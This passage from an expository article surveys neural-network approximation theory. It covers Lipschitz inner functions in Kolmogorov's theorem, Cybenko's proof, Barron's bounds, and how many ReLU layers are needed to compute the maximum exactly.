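2. The inner sum on a box is then a/7 + b/11, with a from 0 to 6 and b from 0 to 10. Different boxes have different sums, because 7 and 11 share no factor, and the sums differ by at least 1/77.
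3. Divide each interval into shorter ones with gaps between them, and let the function rise a little from one to the next, again in multiples of 1/P for new and larger primes P. No later rise may take either function more than a set amount above its first value. Twice that amount is less than 1/77, so each box's sums stay in a range of their own.

Repeating the last step forever gives a staircase in which every step is itself a staircase. Arnold called each grid of boxes a "town", in which the boxes are blocks and the gaps between them are streets. At every scale, a curve on which the inner sum is constant passes through at most one block of a town and otherwise stays in the streets. It therefore never becomes the nearly straight line that the ripple argument needs.

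The flat steps are essential because without them, points in different boxes can have the same sum. In *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem*, Actor and Knepley (2017) first examine a simpler construction, in which the staircases approach a straight line and the inner sum becomes x + √2·y. At every finite stage, different boxes have different sums. In the limit, the points (0.5, 0) and (0, 1/(2√2)), which is about (0, 0.354), both have the sum 0.5, although they lie in different boxes of side 0.1.

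Their working version starts with a function that is flat on the interval from −1 to 1. At each stage it cuts every long flat piece near its middle, opens a small gap there and raises the part to the right. Sometimes the cut falls in an existing gap of one of the shifted copies. The algorithm then puts a short flat piece, a plug, into that older gap, so that no point lies in the gaps of two copies. The function has to make the same rise in what remains of the gap, so it becomes steeper. Actor and Knepley cap the slope at 1/2 after the first stage, 3/4 after the second, 7/8 after the third and so on, so the limit function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

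Song and colleagues write that in most, if not all, existing constructions the derivative of the inner functions is zero almost everywhere. This cannot be true of the Lipschitz inner functions, because a Lipschitz function is the integral of its derivative and would be constant if that derivative were zero almost everywhere. Since the slope stays below 1, the total length of the gaps must be at least the total rise.

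### The outer functions

Lipschitz inner functions do not make the outer functions smooth, because the 2d + 1 outer functions must still encode everything specific to f. Specifying a Lipschitz function of d variables to accuracy ε takes about ε^(−d) bits, while a univariate function with Hölder exponent a and a bounded Hölder constant can encode only about ε^(−1/a) bits. For small ε, the outer functions can therefore encode enough information only if 1/a is at least d, so a is at most 1/d. Having 2d + 1 of them changes only the constant. Schmidt-Hieber shows with a digit-based construction that outer functions of roughly this smoothness are enough.

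For targets with s derivatives, where s is less than d, the same count gives an upper limit of s/d on the smoothness of the functions in the representation. These functions can be less smooth than the limit allows, and the outer function can vary wildly even when f is smooth.

Actor and Knepley announced that they would also extend the Lipschitz property to the outer functions, and expected this to make the formula practical. The bit count rules out such an extension for Lipschitz targets in general when d is 2 or more. The same Baire argument as before shows that it remains impossible even if the Lipschitz constant can depend on the target.

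The limit 1/d on the exponent has a geometric cause. For d = 10, each of the 10¹⁰ boxes of side about 0.1 needs its own interval of inner sums. If the sums lie between 0 and 1, the average interval is at most 10^(−10) long. A Lipschitz target f can change by about 0.1 from one box to another, so a change of 0.1 in f can correspond to a change of order 10^(−10) in the outer function's argument. This matches the exponent 1/10, since (10^(−10))^(1/10) = 0.1. A change of 0.01 in f can correspond to a change of order 10^(−20) in the argument.

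In double precision, the inner sum has a rounding error of about 10^(−16). With exponent 1/10, that can change the output by about 0.025. In single precision, the rounding error is about 6 × 10^(−8), which can change the output by about 0.19. Computing the outer function more carefully does not help, because rounding has already removed the information from its argument.

The 21 outer functions cannot make up for one another's rounding errors. If their arguments are rounded to multiples of 10^(−16), each outer function is in effect a table with 10¹⁶ entries, so the formula has about 2 × 10¹⁷ entries in total. Approximating an arbitrary Lipschitz target to within 0.01 takes about 10²⁰ bits, or several hundred bits per entry, but a number between 0 and 1 stored to within 0.01 holds only about seven bits.

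Extra digits solve the rounding problem, and Actor and Knepley used extended precision even for the inner function alone. With ten inputs, an accuracy of 0.001 requires an argument with about 30 digits, three for each input. But the outer functions still have to be stored, which takes 10¹⁰ bits (more than a gigabyte) for an accuracy of 0.1 and 10²⁰ bits (about twelve exabytes) for an accuracy of 0.01.

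Poggio and Girosi drew the conclusion about precision in 1989, and the roughness was one of their reasons for doubting that the theorem matters for learning. They wrote that little seemed to be known about the smoothness of the outer functions, but observed that these need at least as many bits as f. For the 784 pixels of a small photograph, a change of 0.1 in f can correspond to a change of 10^(−784) in an outer function's argument, which is far below the smallest positive number that double precision can store, about 5 × 10^(−324).

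## Cybenko's theorem of 1989 and how its proof works

Cybenko's theorem states that, for any continuous sigmoidal activation function σ, networks with one hidden layer are dense among the continuous functions on the unit cube. No finite set of fixed weighted sums of the inputs is enough to approximate every continuous function, but these networks are not limited to such a set because every unit has its own weights, which can take any values.

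The function σ doesn't have to be increasing, and the weights can be as large as necessary. Cybenko pointed out that Kolmogorov's exact formula uses several different nonlinear functions, while these networks repeat a single one. He compared the networks to finite Fourier series, which approximate a function by adding up sines and cosines.

### A weighing that gives zero for every unit

The proof is by contradiction, and it generalises the argument about xy and the corners of the square. That argument gave (0, 0) and (1, 1) the weight +1 and (1, 0) and (0, 1) the weight −1, so the weighted total was 0 for every sum g₁(x) + g₂(y) but 1 for xy. A signed measure is a more general assignment of positive and negative weights, which can be placed at single points or spread over regions. A function's weighted total is then its integral over the cube with respect to the measure.

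Suppose there is a target function that networks of any size miss by at least a fixed amount. Networks and their limits resemble a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Height above such a plane is zero on the plane and nonzero off it. The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees a similar height for functions, a continuous linear rule that gives 0 for every network and a nonzero number for the missed target. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such rule integrates the function against some signed measure. So there would be a nonzero signed measure against which σ(w·x + b) integrates to 0 for every choice of w and b.

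The next step makes the units steeper by increasing a factor λ. As λ grows, the unit σ(λ(w·x + b) + c) approaches 1 where w·x + b > 0 and 0 where w·x + b < 0, and it equals σ(c) on the boundary w·x + b = 0. The unit has total 0 for every λ and its values stay bounded, so by Lebesgue's bounded convergence theorem the limit also has total 0. The weight of the half-space where w·x + b > 0, plus σ(c) times the weight of its boundary, is therefore 0. This is true for every c, and σ takes more than one value, so both weights are 0.

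The weights on the four corners fail this test. The half-plane x + y > 1.5 contains only the corner (1, 1), so its weight is 1. For the single logistic unit σ(20(x + y − 1.5)), the weighted sum over the four corners is about 0.9999.

If all weights were positive, the proof would end here, because some half-space contains the whole cube. But positive and negative weights could still cancel in every half-space, so Cybenko goes one step further:

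1. The difference of two parallel half-spaces is a strip, so every strip has weight 0.
2. A step function that is constant on thin parallel strips comes as close as we like to cos(w·x) or sin(w·x), so these waves also have total 0, for every w.
3. The totals of all the waves make up the measure's Fourier transform, and only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that is 0 everywhere. This is because sums of waves can approximate every continuous function on the cube, so every continuous function has total 0.

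This contradicts the assumption that the measure is nonzero, so there is no missed target.

The proof does not produce a network because it never works with a particular f. If some continuous function could not be approximated, the Hahn–Banach theorem would guarantee that the linear rule exists, but the rest of the argument shows that it cannot. The proof also gives no bound on N, the number of terms. Cybenko wrote that he had dealt only with existence and strongly suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". He had given a constructive proof in 1988, but for networks with two hidden layers.

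Cybenko also applied the theorem to classification, where the target is 1 on some region and 0 elsewhere. This target jumps at the region's edge, so a continuous network must be off by at least 1/2 somewhere near the edge. However, Lusin's theorem shows that the target agrees with some continuous function except on a set of volume less than ε, for any ε > 0. A network that approximates this function to within ε is therefore also within ε of the target outside that set.

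### Four units that multiply

For some targets it is easy to write down a network. The product xy needs only four units with any smooth σ whose second derivative at some point b is not 0:

xy ≈ [σ(b + h(x + y)) + σ(b − h(x + y)) − σ(b + h(x − y)) − σ(b − h(x − y))] / (4h²σ″(b)).

For small t, σ(b + t) + σ(b − t) is about 2σ(b) + t²σ″(b), because the linear parts cancel. The first two units therefore give (x + y)², and the other two give (x − y)². The constants 2σ(b) also cancel, and the difference of the two squares is 4xy.

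For the logistic function at b = 1, the second derivative is about −0.0909, so with h = 0.1 the output weights are about 275 in size. At x = 0.3 and y = 0.5 the network returns 0.1499 instead of 0.15. The error on the unit square is largest at (1, 1), where the network returns 0.9955 instead of 1. The error shrinks like h² while the output weights grow like 1/h², so h = 0.01 lowers the largest error from 0.0045 to 0.000045 and raises the weights to about 27,500.

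In practice, rounding error limits how small h can be. Single precision stores a logistic unit's value between 0.5 and 1 to within about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and an output weight of 27,500 magnifies this error to about 0.0008. At h = 0.01, the rounding error is already larger than the error of the formula.

A different b greatly improves the trade-off. At b ≈ 2.29 the fourth derivative of the logistic function is 0, so the error shrinks like h⁴. With h = 0.1, the error is about 0.000007 and the output weights are about 367. The weights still grow without limit as the error goes to zero.

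### No best network

No finite sum of logistic units equals xy on the square. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, noted that a network of logistic units always computes an analytic function, so it cannot equal every continuous target. This does not rule out xy, which is also analytic. But two analytic functions that agree on the square agree on the whole plane, so a network that equalled xy on the square would equal it everywhere. That is impossible because the network's output never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its output weights, while xy grows without limit. For the network with h = 0.1, that sum is about 1,100, and xy is 1,600 at x = y = 40.

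Four logistic units can therefore come arbitrarily close to xy but never equal it, so no four-unit network is best for this target. Every such network has some error, and another with a small enough h has less. The same is true for every N above four.

Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Networks and the Best Approximation Property*, proved that this problem starts with two units. The two-unit networks (σ(t + δ) − σ(t))/δ approach the derivative of σ as δ goes to 0. For the logistic function, this derivative is 1/(2 + 2 cosh t), which no finite sum of logistic units equals. One way to see this is to extend the functions to complex t. Near t = πi, the logistic function grows like 1 over the distance to that point, but its derivative grows like 1 over the distance squared. A finite sum of logistic units grows at most at the first rate, so it can't equal the derivative.

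Training a four-unit network on xy can keep lowering the error without ever reaching a best network, and some of the weights must grow without limit as the error approaches zero. Girosi and Poggio suspected a connection with the degeneracies seen in practice, where changing the weights hardly affects the output. Capping the size of all the weights guarantees that a best network exists, but its error on xy is above zero. A best network also exists if the hidden weights are fixed in advance and only the output weights can change.

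### Which activation functions work

Several groups proved similar theorems at about the same time as Cybenko. Funahashi required the activation function to be bounded, increasing and continuous. He started from a formula by Irie and Miyake that writes the target as an integral over infinitely many units. The formula needs an activation function with a finite integral. A sigmoid does not have one, so he used the difference of two shifted sigmoids, which is a bump with a finite integral. He then replaced the integral over units with a finite sum. He also gave another proof, for networks with two hidden layers, based on Sprecher's version of Kolmogorov's theorem.

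Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White allowed increasing activation functions with jumps. According to Pinkus's *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999), they first let the network multiply the outputs of units, then used cosines to remove the products. This works because the identity cos u · cos v = (cos(u + v) + cos(u − v))/2 turns a product into a sum.

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended Cybenko's measure-theoretic argument to every continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation function. He concluded that universality comes from the architecture, not from the choice of activation function.

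Moshe Leshno, Vladimir Lin, Allan Pinkus and Shimon Schocken proved in 1993 that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation function can approximate every continuous function on a compact set to any accuracy if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. Pinkus later noted that the result is essentially contained in work by Laurent Schwartz from 1944.

A polynomial activation function of degree m fails because the network's output is always a polynomial of degree at most m, however many units it has. For example, a network of squaring units with one input can only compute polynomials of degree at most 2, so it cannot come arbitrarily close to the exponential function. Two squaring units can, however, compute xy exactly, which no number of logistic units can do.

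Pinkus's proof that all other continuous activation functions work uses the same idea as the four units for xy:

1. If σ is smooth and not a polynomial, there is a point b where none of its derivatives is 0. Combining k + 1 units with inputs close to b gives a difference quotient that approaches t^k times the k-th derivative at b. So networks come arbitrarily close to every power of t, and by Weierstrass's theorem to every continuous function of one variable.
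2. Every polynomial in several variables is a sum of powers of weighted sums, just as xy is a combination of the squares of x + y and x − y. This extends the result to any number of inputs.
3. If σ has corners, averaging it over small shifts gives a smooth function, and networks can approximate this average by adding up shifted copies of σ. At least one such average is not a polynomial, or σ would be one too.

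The condition covers the ReLU, which is unbounded and therefore outside Hornik's theorem. Cybenko's theorem also covers the ReLU indirectly, because the difference of two ReLUs, max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1), is a continuous sigmoidal function.

Cybenko's proof makes the hidden weights very large, so that the units approximate step functions, whereas Pinkus's proof makes them very small and compensates with very large output weights.

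### How many units smooth targets need

Pinkus's argument also gives an estimate of the number of units, N. A polynomial of degree k in d variables can approximate a function with s bounded derivatives to within an error of order k^(−s). Writing the polynomial as a sum of powers takes about k^(d−1) weighted sums, with about k units for each, so N is about k^d. The error is therefore of order N^(−s/d), and reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−d/s) units.

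Ignoring constant factors, for ten inputs and ε = 0.1 this is 10¹⁰ units if the target has one derivative, 100,000 if it has two and 100 if it has five. The exponent d/s also appears in the metric entropy of these functions, so the number of units grows at about the same rate as the number of bits needed to describe the target.

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that if a network's P parameters depend continuously on the target, the worst-case error over targets with s bounded derivatives is at least about P^(−s/d), where d is the dimension of the cube. They divided the cube into at least P + 1 cells, put a bump in each, and considered all the targets obtained by scaling or flipping each bump. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous method must assign the same parameters to some target f with at least one full-height bump and to its negative −f. The same network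 then approximates both, so its error on one of them is at least the height of a full bump. Bumps with s bounded derivatives can be about P^(−s/d) high, which gives the bound.

Without the continuity condition, a method can choose very different networks for similar target functions, which can give better approximations for some activation functions. The gain is small for logistic units, because Pinkus reports a lower bound of order (N log N)^(−s/d) by Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir that does not assume continuity. But Maiorov and Pinkus constructed a smooth, increasing sigmoidal function that reaches N^(−s/(d−1)), the best rate possible for any sum of N ridge functions. Pinkus calls activation functions of this kind "unacceptably complex". Similar constructions with two hidden layers can reach any accuracy with a fixed number of units.

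In the polynomial construction, the hidden weights can be the same for every target, and only the output weights have to change. But the hidden weights may have to be extremely close together. For one input and 2m + 1 units, Li, Mao and Xu (2026) calculate in *Sharp Sobolev Approximation on General Domains by Linearized Shallow Networks* that the usual safe choice of the spacing h shrinks roughly like m^(−m). For m = 20 this is about 10⁻²⁶, far too small for double precision. They add that other constructions can avoid such small weights. Their own construction spreads the parameters over ordinary intervals and still achieves the rate N^(−s/d) in root-mean-square error. It works for tanh, the logistic function and several other activation functions.

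Fu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Sobolev Approximation by Deterministic and Random Shallow Sigmoidal Networks*, reach the same rate with a regular design. They spread about n^(d−1) directions evenly over the sphere and give each about n evenly spaced thresholds. Choosing the directions and thresholds at random increases the number of units needed by only a logarithmic factor. In tests with two, three and ten inputs, they fitted the output weights to values of known targets, and the errors fell at close to the predicted rates. *Fully Deterministic Shallow Neural Networks with Localized Activations* (2026) gives a similar result with a bound on the output weights, whose sum grows no faster than a fixed power of the resolution.

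In these designs, as in Kolmogorov's formula, the hidden part is the same for every target. But it has to grow as the permitted error shrinks, and no other fixed set of N functions can achieve a better rate than N^(−s/d).

### Barron's smaller class of targets

Andrew Barron found a class of targets for which adjusting the hidden weights makes a big difference. The Fourier transform writes a function as a mixture of waves. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, multiplies the strength of each wave by its frequency and adds up the results to get a constant C. If C is finite, then for every N a network with N sigmoidal units has a root-mean-square error of at most

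2rC/√N

on a ball of radius r. The exponent of N does not depend on the number of inputs.

The proof uses random sampling. Each wave is a mixture of steps, so the target is an average over a very large population of step units. If we draw N of these units at random and average them, the typical error falls like 1/√N, as in an opinion poll of N people. At least one sample must do as well as the average sample, so some network of N units has an error no larger than this.

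Barron also proved that for this class, no set of N functions fixed in advance can guarantee a root-mean-square error smaller than order N^(−1/d) for every target. With ten inputs, an error of 0.01 requires about 10²⁰ fixed functions, compared with 10,000 adjustable units if 2rC = 1. So the random designs of Fu and Wang are as good as adjustable units for targets with s derivatives in general, but much worse for Barron's class.

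The constant C can depend on the number of inputs, d. For the bell-shaped target exp(−|x − m|²/2), where m is the centre of the cube, C is at most √d and the cube fits in a ball of radius √d/2. The bound is then d/√N, so with ten inputs a million units guarantee an error of at most 0.01. For some other smooth targets, C grows exponentially with d, and so does the number of units needed to guarantee a given error.

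The class is also restrictive, since bounded first derivatives are necessary but not sufficient for membership. Barron shows that a function belongs to the class if its derivatives are square-integrable up to the first whole-number order above 1 + d/2, which is seven for ten inputs. But with seven derivatives, the general rate N^(−s/d) is N^(−0.7), which is already better than Barron's N^(−1/2). His theorem is therefore most useful for functions in the class that have fewer derivatives.

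Barron showed that one can add the units one at a time and keep the same rate, but he knew of no algorithm that provably finds them in time polynomial in d. The bound also assumes that the target is known, so it does not by itself determine how many samples a network needs.

Later work improved the rate slightly. Mukherjee and Talukdar credit Yuly Makovoz with the rate N^(−1/2−1/(2d)), with matching lower bounds, which gives N^(−0.55) for ten inputs. In *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Mao and Xu (2026) state that ReLU networks and a closely related class have a sharp rate of N^(−1/2−3/(2d)), or N^(−0.65) for ten inputs. Both improvements to the exponent shrink toward zero as d grows.

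Liao, Ming and Yu (2025), in *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks*, admit rougher targets by weighting each wave by roughly the square root of its frequency instead of the frequency itself. Networks with one hidden layer still reach the N^(−1/2) rate, and the constant in the root-mean-square bound does not depend on d, but it is large. The bound is about 124 times the norm of the target divided by √N, so it takes about 1.5 million units to guarantee an error of a tenth of the norm. Their bound for the uniform error has an extra factor that grows with √d and √(ln N).

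They show that depth helps for still rougher targets. If the waves are weighted by the frequency to the power 1/4, the error falls as N^(−1/4) with one hidden layer and as N^(−1/2) with two hidden layers of N ReLUs each. Their lower bounds match these rates up to a logarithmic factor.

Mao and Xu argue that rates like Barron's do not show that neural networks escape the curse of dimensionality. They count the bits needed to describe the target functions and conclude that the rates are good because the class of targets is small. Ignoring constants, describing a function in the class for ReLU networks with ten inputs to a root-mean-square error of 0.01 takes only about 1,200 bits, while a Lipschitz function of ten variables takes about 10²⁰.

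## Functions that ReLU networks compute exactly

No finite number of logistic units equals |x − 0.5|, but two ReLU units do:

|x − 0.5| = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x).

A continuous function is piecewise linear if finitely many flat-sided regions cover its domain and, on each region, the function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Every ReLU network computes such a function because it composes weighted sums and ReLUs, which are both continuous and piecewise linear. So no ReLU network exactly computes xy or any other curved function. Conversely, Raman Arora and three colleagues showed in 2018 that ReLU networks can exactly compute every continuous piecewise linear function.

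With one input, one hidden layer is enough, because each change of slope takes one unit. One hidden layer also gives the larger of two numbers. Writing σ for the ReLU,

max(x, y) = σ(x) − σ(−x) + σ(y − x).

The first two units together return x, and the third adds y − x when y is larger.

### Bends along whole lines

One hidden layer fails with three numbers, even if one of them is fixed at 0. The function max(0, x, y) is 0 where x and y are both negative, and elsewhere it equals the larger of x and y. It bends along three rays that start at the origin: the negative x-axis, the negative y-axis and the upper half of the diagonal x = y. A network with one hidden layer cannot have a bend that stops:

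1. A single unit c σ(w·x + b) bends along the line w·x + b = 0. Crossing the line changes the unit's slope by the same amount at every point of the line.
2. Several units may share a line. Their changes of slope add up to one total, which is also the same all along the line. Units with other lines affect this one only where the lines cross.
3. The network therefore bends along the whole line or, if the total is zero, along none of it.
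4. When max(0, x, y) crosses the y-axis from left to right below the origin, its slope in x changes from 0 to 1. Above the origin it equals y on both sides of the axis, so there is no change.

The argument works for any number of units. Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, credit the result to a 2017 paper by Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu.

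On any bounded region, one hidden layer still comes within any ε of max(0, x, y), by the density theorem. On the whole plane it cannot even keep the error bounded. Suppose first that the units have no constants b. Since σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, the difference between the network's outputs at a point and at the opposite point is a weighted sum of the inputs. Now go around the hexagon

(1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1)

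and alternately add and subtract the values. The network gives 0 and the target gives 1, so one of the six errors is at least 1/6. On a hexagon t times as large, one is at least t/6. Putting the constants back changes the output by at most a fixed amount, however far out the point is, so the error still grows without limit.

A second hidden layer with a single unit solves the problem:

max(0, x, y) = σ(σ(x) − σ(−x) + σ(y − x)).

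The inner sum is max(x, y), which bends along the whole line x = y. The outer unit outputs zero where x and y are both negative, which removes the half of the bend that the target function doesn't have.

### How many layers the maximum needs

Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of d variables is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the largest of d + 1 weighted sums of the inputs with added constants. A ReLU network with enough hidden layers to compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers can therefore compute any of these functions. Arora and colleagues computed the maximum by comparing the numbers in pairs in each hidden layer and keeping the larger of each pair, which takes log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. For ten inputs, each term requires the maximum of 11 numbers. Successive layers reduce these to 6, 3, 2 and then 1, so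 four hidden layers with 34 units in total are enough for a term.

Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that the tournament is optimal. The conjecture does hold for networks whose weights are whole numbers, as Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved in 2023. It failed in general two years later, when Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers instead of three. Their formula is half of a signed sum of nine terms. One of them is

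P₁ = max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) ).

The first hidden layer computes the three inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. The other eight terms also take two hidden layers. If x₁ is the largest number, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs. For the numbers 4, 1, 3, 2 and 0, the added terms are 8, 5, 7, 6 and 5, and the subtracted terms are 7, 6, 5 and 5. The total is 8, and half of that is the maximum, 4.

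Bakaev and colleagues applied the formula repeatedly to reduce the depth for d inputs to log₃(d − 1) + 1, rounded up, which is three hidden layers for ten inputs. Rueß and colleagues then used a computer to find two-layer formulas for up to twelve numbers. They fixed a family of two-layer terms and looked for coefficients that make their sum equal the maximum. Since the order of the inputs doesn't affect the maximum, they needed to check only sorted inputs, for which every pairwise maximum in the first layer is one of the inputs. This left a system of linear equations, which they solved in exact fractions. For twelve numbers, the system had over 12 million unknowns. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently reached eight numbers with a similar method.

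Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues showed in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (October 2026) that two hidden layers are enough to compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly, whatever the number of inputs d. For d ≥ 2 this is the best possible bound, because max(0, x, y) needs two hidden layers.

### Building a triangle from pyramids

The proof represents functions as shapes. For example, max(0, x, y) becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the coefficients of x and y in its three terms. The maximum of m numbers corresponds to a simplex, the generalisation of the triangle to m − 1 dimensions. Adding two functions means adding every point of one shape to every point of the other, and taking the larger of two functions gives the smallest convex shape that contains both shapes.

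A ReLU unit without a constant term corresponds to a line segment. One hidden layer can therefore represent sums of segments, such as parallelograms, and differences of such sums, but not a triangle. A unit in the second layer can also represent a pyramid whose base is a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Brunck and colleagues had to show that adding and subtracting such pyramids can produce any simplex.

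For three numbers, they enlarge the triangle by a factor of three and cut it along the three lines through its centre that are parallel to its sides. This gives three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. The parallelograms correspond to functions that one hidden layer can compute. For m numbers, they enlarge the simplex by a factor of m, and every piece is either a copy of the original simplex or a sum of lower-dimensional simplices. They then list pyramids, some counted as negative, that together cover each piece a known number of times. Rearranging expresses the simplex in terms of pyramids and lower-dimensional shapes. The lower-dimensional shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which the proof handles by induction.

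Brunck and colleagues credit the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 with proposing the constructions behind this count. It then formalized in Lean the proof that two layers compute the maximum, so this theorem has been checked by machine. As of June, Kolmogorov's theorem had not.

Exactly representing a function with curved pieces requires a different activation function. *Exact Representation of Piecewise Polynomial Finite Element Functions by Two-Hidden-Layer Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses powers of the ReLU to represent the piecewise polynomials that engineers use in simulations. The construction needs no training, because the geometry and the polynomial degree determine the hidden weights, and linear algebra gives the output weights.

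### The price of two layers

The weights in Brunck and colleagues' formula involve division by m!. Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Matthias Merkert's lower bound implies that a two-layer network for the maximum of m numbers must have, for every prime p with p² < m, a weight whose denominator is divisible by p. For ten numbers, these primes are 2 and 3. Computers store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2, so a two-layer network with such weights cannot compute the maximum of ten or more numbers exactly, even if the computer adds and multiplies without rounding.

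Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, shows that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and whole-number weights cannot compute the maximum of six numbers but can compute twice the maximum. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple of the maximum that such a network can compute is either two or six, and it is not known which. If it is two, a network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of seven numbers using binary fractions as weights.

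Width is a bigger obstacle than depth. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit network for the maximum of m numbers. Its first layer has about m²/2 units, but the width of its second layer grows like 2 raised to a multiple of m log m. For the 11 numbers that ten inputs require, the network has 67 units in the first layer and about 7 × 10¹³ in the second, compared with 34 units in the four-layer tournament.

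Much smaller networks exist in some cases. For the maximum of six numbers, Zimmermann's second layer has about 316,000 units, while the network in Myrisiotis (2026), *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, has 17 units in the first layer and 41 in the second. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that the width for two hidden layers must grow at least like m². It is still unknown where the minimum width lies between m² and Zimmermann's width.

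These sizes depend on the target function, not on ε, because the representation is exact. For a function with p different linear pieces, the best known bound on the number of terms in Wang and Sun's formula is of order p^(d+1).

### Matching a finite set of points

A data set fixes the target at only n points, and a network with one hidden layer can match any labels there. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave a short construction in 2017:

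1. Choose input weights w for which w·x is different at every data point, and sort the points by this number, t.
2. Give all n units the same weights w. Place each unit's threshold below its own point but not below the previous one.
3. The first point then switches on only the first unit, the second point the first two, and so on. Choose the output weights in that order, each to make the next label correct.

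Suppose the points lie at t = 1, 2 and 4, with labels 5, −1 and 2. A network with hidden units σ(t), σ(t − 1) and σ(t − 2) and output weights 5, −11 and 7.5 fits them exactly. At t = 4, for example, its output is 20 − 33 + 15 = 2.

The network has d shared input weights, n thresholds and n output weights, for a total of 2n + d adjustable numbers. For n = 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072 and the total is 103,072. The network can fit even random labels exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new points well.

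Other constructions use fewer units. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite a 1988 theorem by Eric Baum that n/d step units, rounded up, are enough to separate n points into two classes. They state it for arbitrary points, but it holds only for points in general position. If the points lie on one line and their classes alternate, n − 1 units are needed, because the output must change n − 1 times along the line and each unit allows only one change. With one input, a second hidden layer reduces the number of units needed. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) constructs a network that passes through N² points with layers of order N units. This is possible because the output of one second-layer unit can bend once in each of about N groups of points.

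Exact fitting is also possible for a more general reason. A function's values at n points form a list of n numbers, so the possible lists make up an n-dimensional space. Sums and multiples of networks are networks, so the lists that networks with any number of units produce form a subspace. By universal approximation, this subspace comes arbitrarily close to every list. In a finite-dimensional space, a subspace that does so contains every point. A plane through the origin in three dimensions, for example, stays a positive distance away from any point off it.

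A network with one hidden layer of n sigmoidal units can exactly match any labels at n distinct points of the cube. Some continuous function on the cube takes those labels at the points, and by Cybenko's theorem networks come arbitrarily close to it. The lists of outputs that networks can produce at the n points form a linear subspace of n-dimensional space, and a subspace that comes arbitrarily close to every list contains every list. Because the space has n dimensions, n units are enough. A finite number of logistic units cannot equal |x − 0.5| on an interval, but a million of them can equal it at any million points.

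This reasoning fails on the whole cube because the space of continuous functions there is infinite-dimensional, and a dense subspace, such as the polynomials, need not contain every continuous function.

### Networks in computer arithmetic

A computer can also represent only finitely many inputs. Single precision has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, so a network with ten inputs in that range has about 10⁹³ possible input points. The network can match the target at all of them without equalling it at every real point.

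The best possible output at such a point is the correctly rounded value, which is the target's true value rounded to a number the format can hold. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that for any real function on the cube from −1 to 1, continuous or not, and any activation function that meets a technical condition, some network returns the correctly rounded value at every floating-point input. Unlike the argument about subspaces, the theorem accounts for rounding in the network's own additions and multiplications.

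The network in the theorem is also exact on ranges of inputs when evaluated with interval arithmetic, which replaces each operation on numbers with one on ranges. The ends of the computed range are exactly the smallest and largest rounded values of the target over the given inputs. For most networks, interval arithmetic gives too wide a range, because it treats repeated uses of a variable as independent. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1.

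The theorem does not avoid the curse of dimensionality. An arbitrary target can take unrelated values at all 10⁹³ input points, so even if every output is 0 or 1, a network needs about 10⁹³ bits of weights to reproduce the worst such target.

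## The dispute over whether Kolmogorov's theorem matters for neural networks

A ReLU network can exactly represent only piecewise linear functions, whereas Kolmogorov's formula can represent any continuous function. In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that the formula has the structure of a neural network. Researchers then argued over whether this matters for the networks people train, a debate that Schmidt-Hieber called longstanding in 2020.

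### Kolmogorov's formula as a network

For two inputs, ten units in the first hidden layer apply the inner functions. Five units in the second hidden layer each add two of the results and apply an outer function, and the output unit adds those five values. *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Kůrková, 1992) reports that Hecht-Nielsen placed the inner functions on the connections instead, which leaves one hidden layer of 2d + 1 units for d inputs. Funahashi counts four layers in the same formula because he includes the input and output layers.

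Hecht-Nielsen also noticed that a network with several outputs can use the same fixed inner functions for all of them. With two inputs and three outputs, the network needs ten inner functions in total and five outer functions for each output. That makes 25 functions, compared with 45 for three separate networks.

According to Funahashi, Uesaka connected Kolmogorov's theorem to neural networks in 1971, and Poggio did so in 1983. Funahashi also saw a problem with this connection, because the units do not apply a given sigmoid.

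### Girosi and Poggio's objections

The best-known reply is a five-page note by Girosi and Poggio (1989), *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. Their longer memo from the same year gives the full argument and calls the theorem only "almost irrelevant" for networks that learn.

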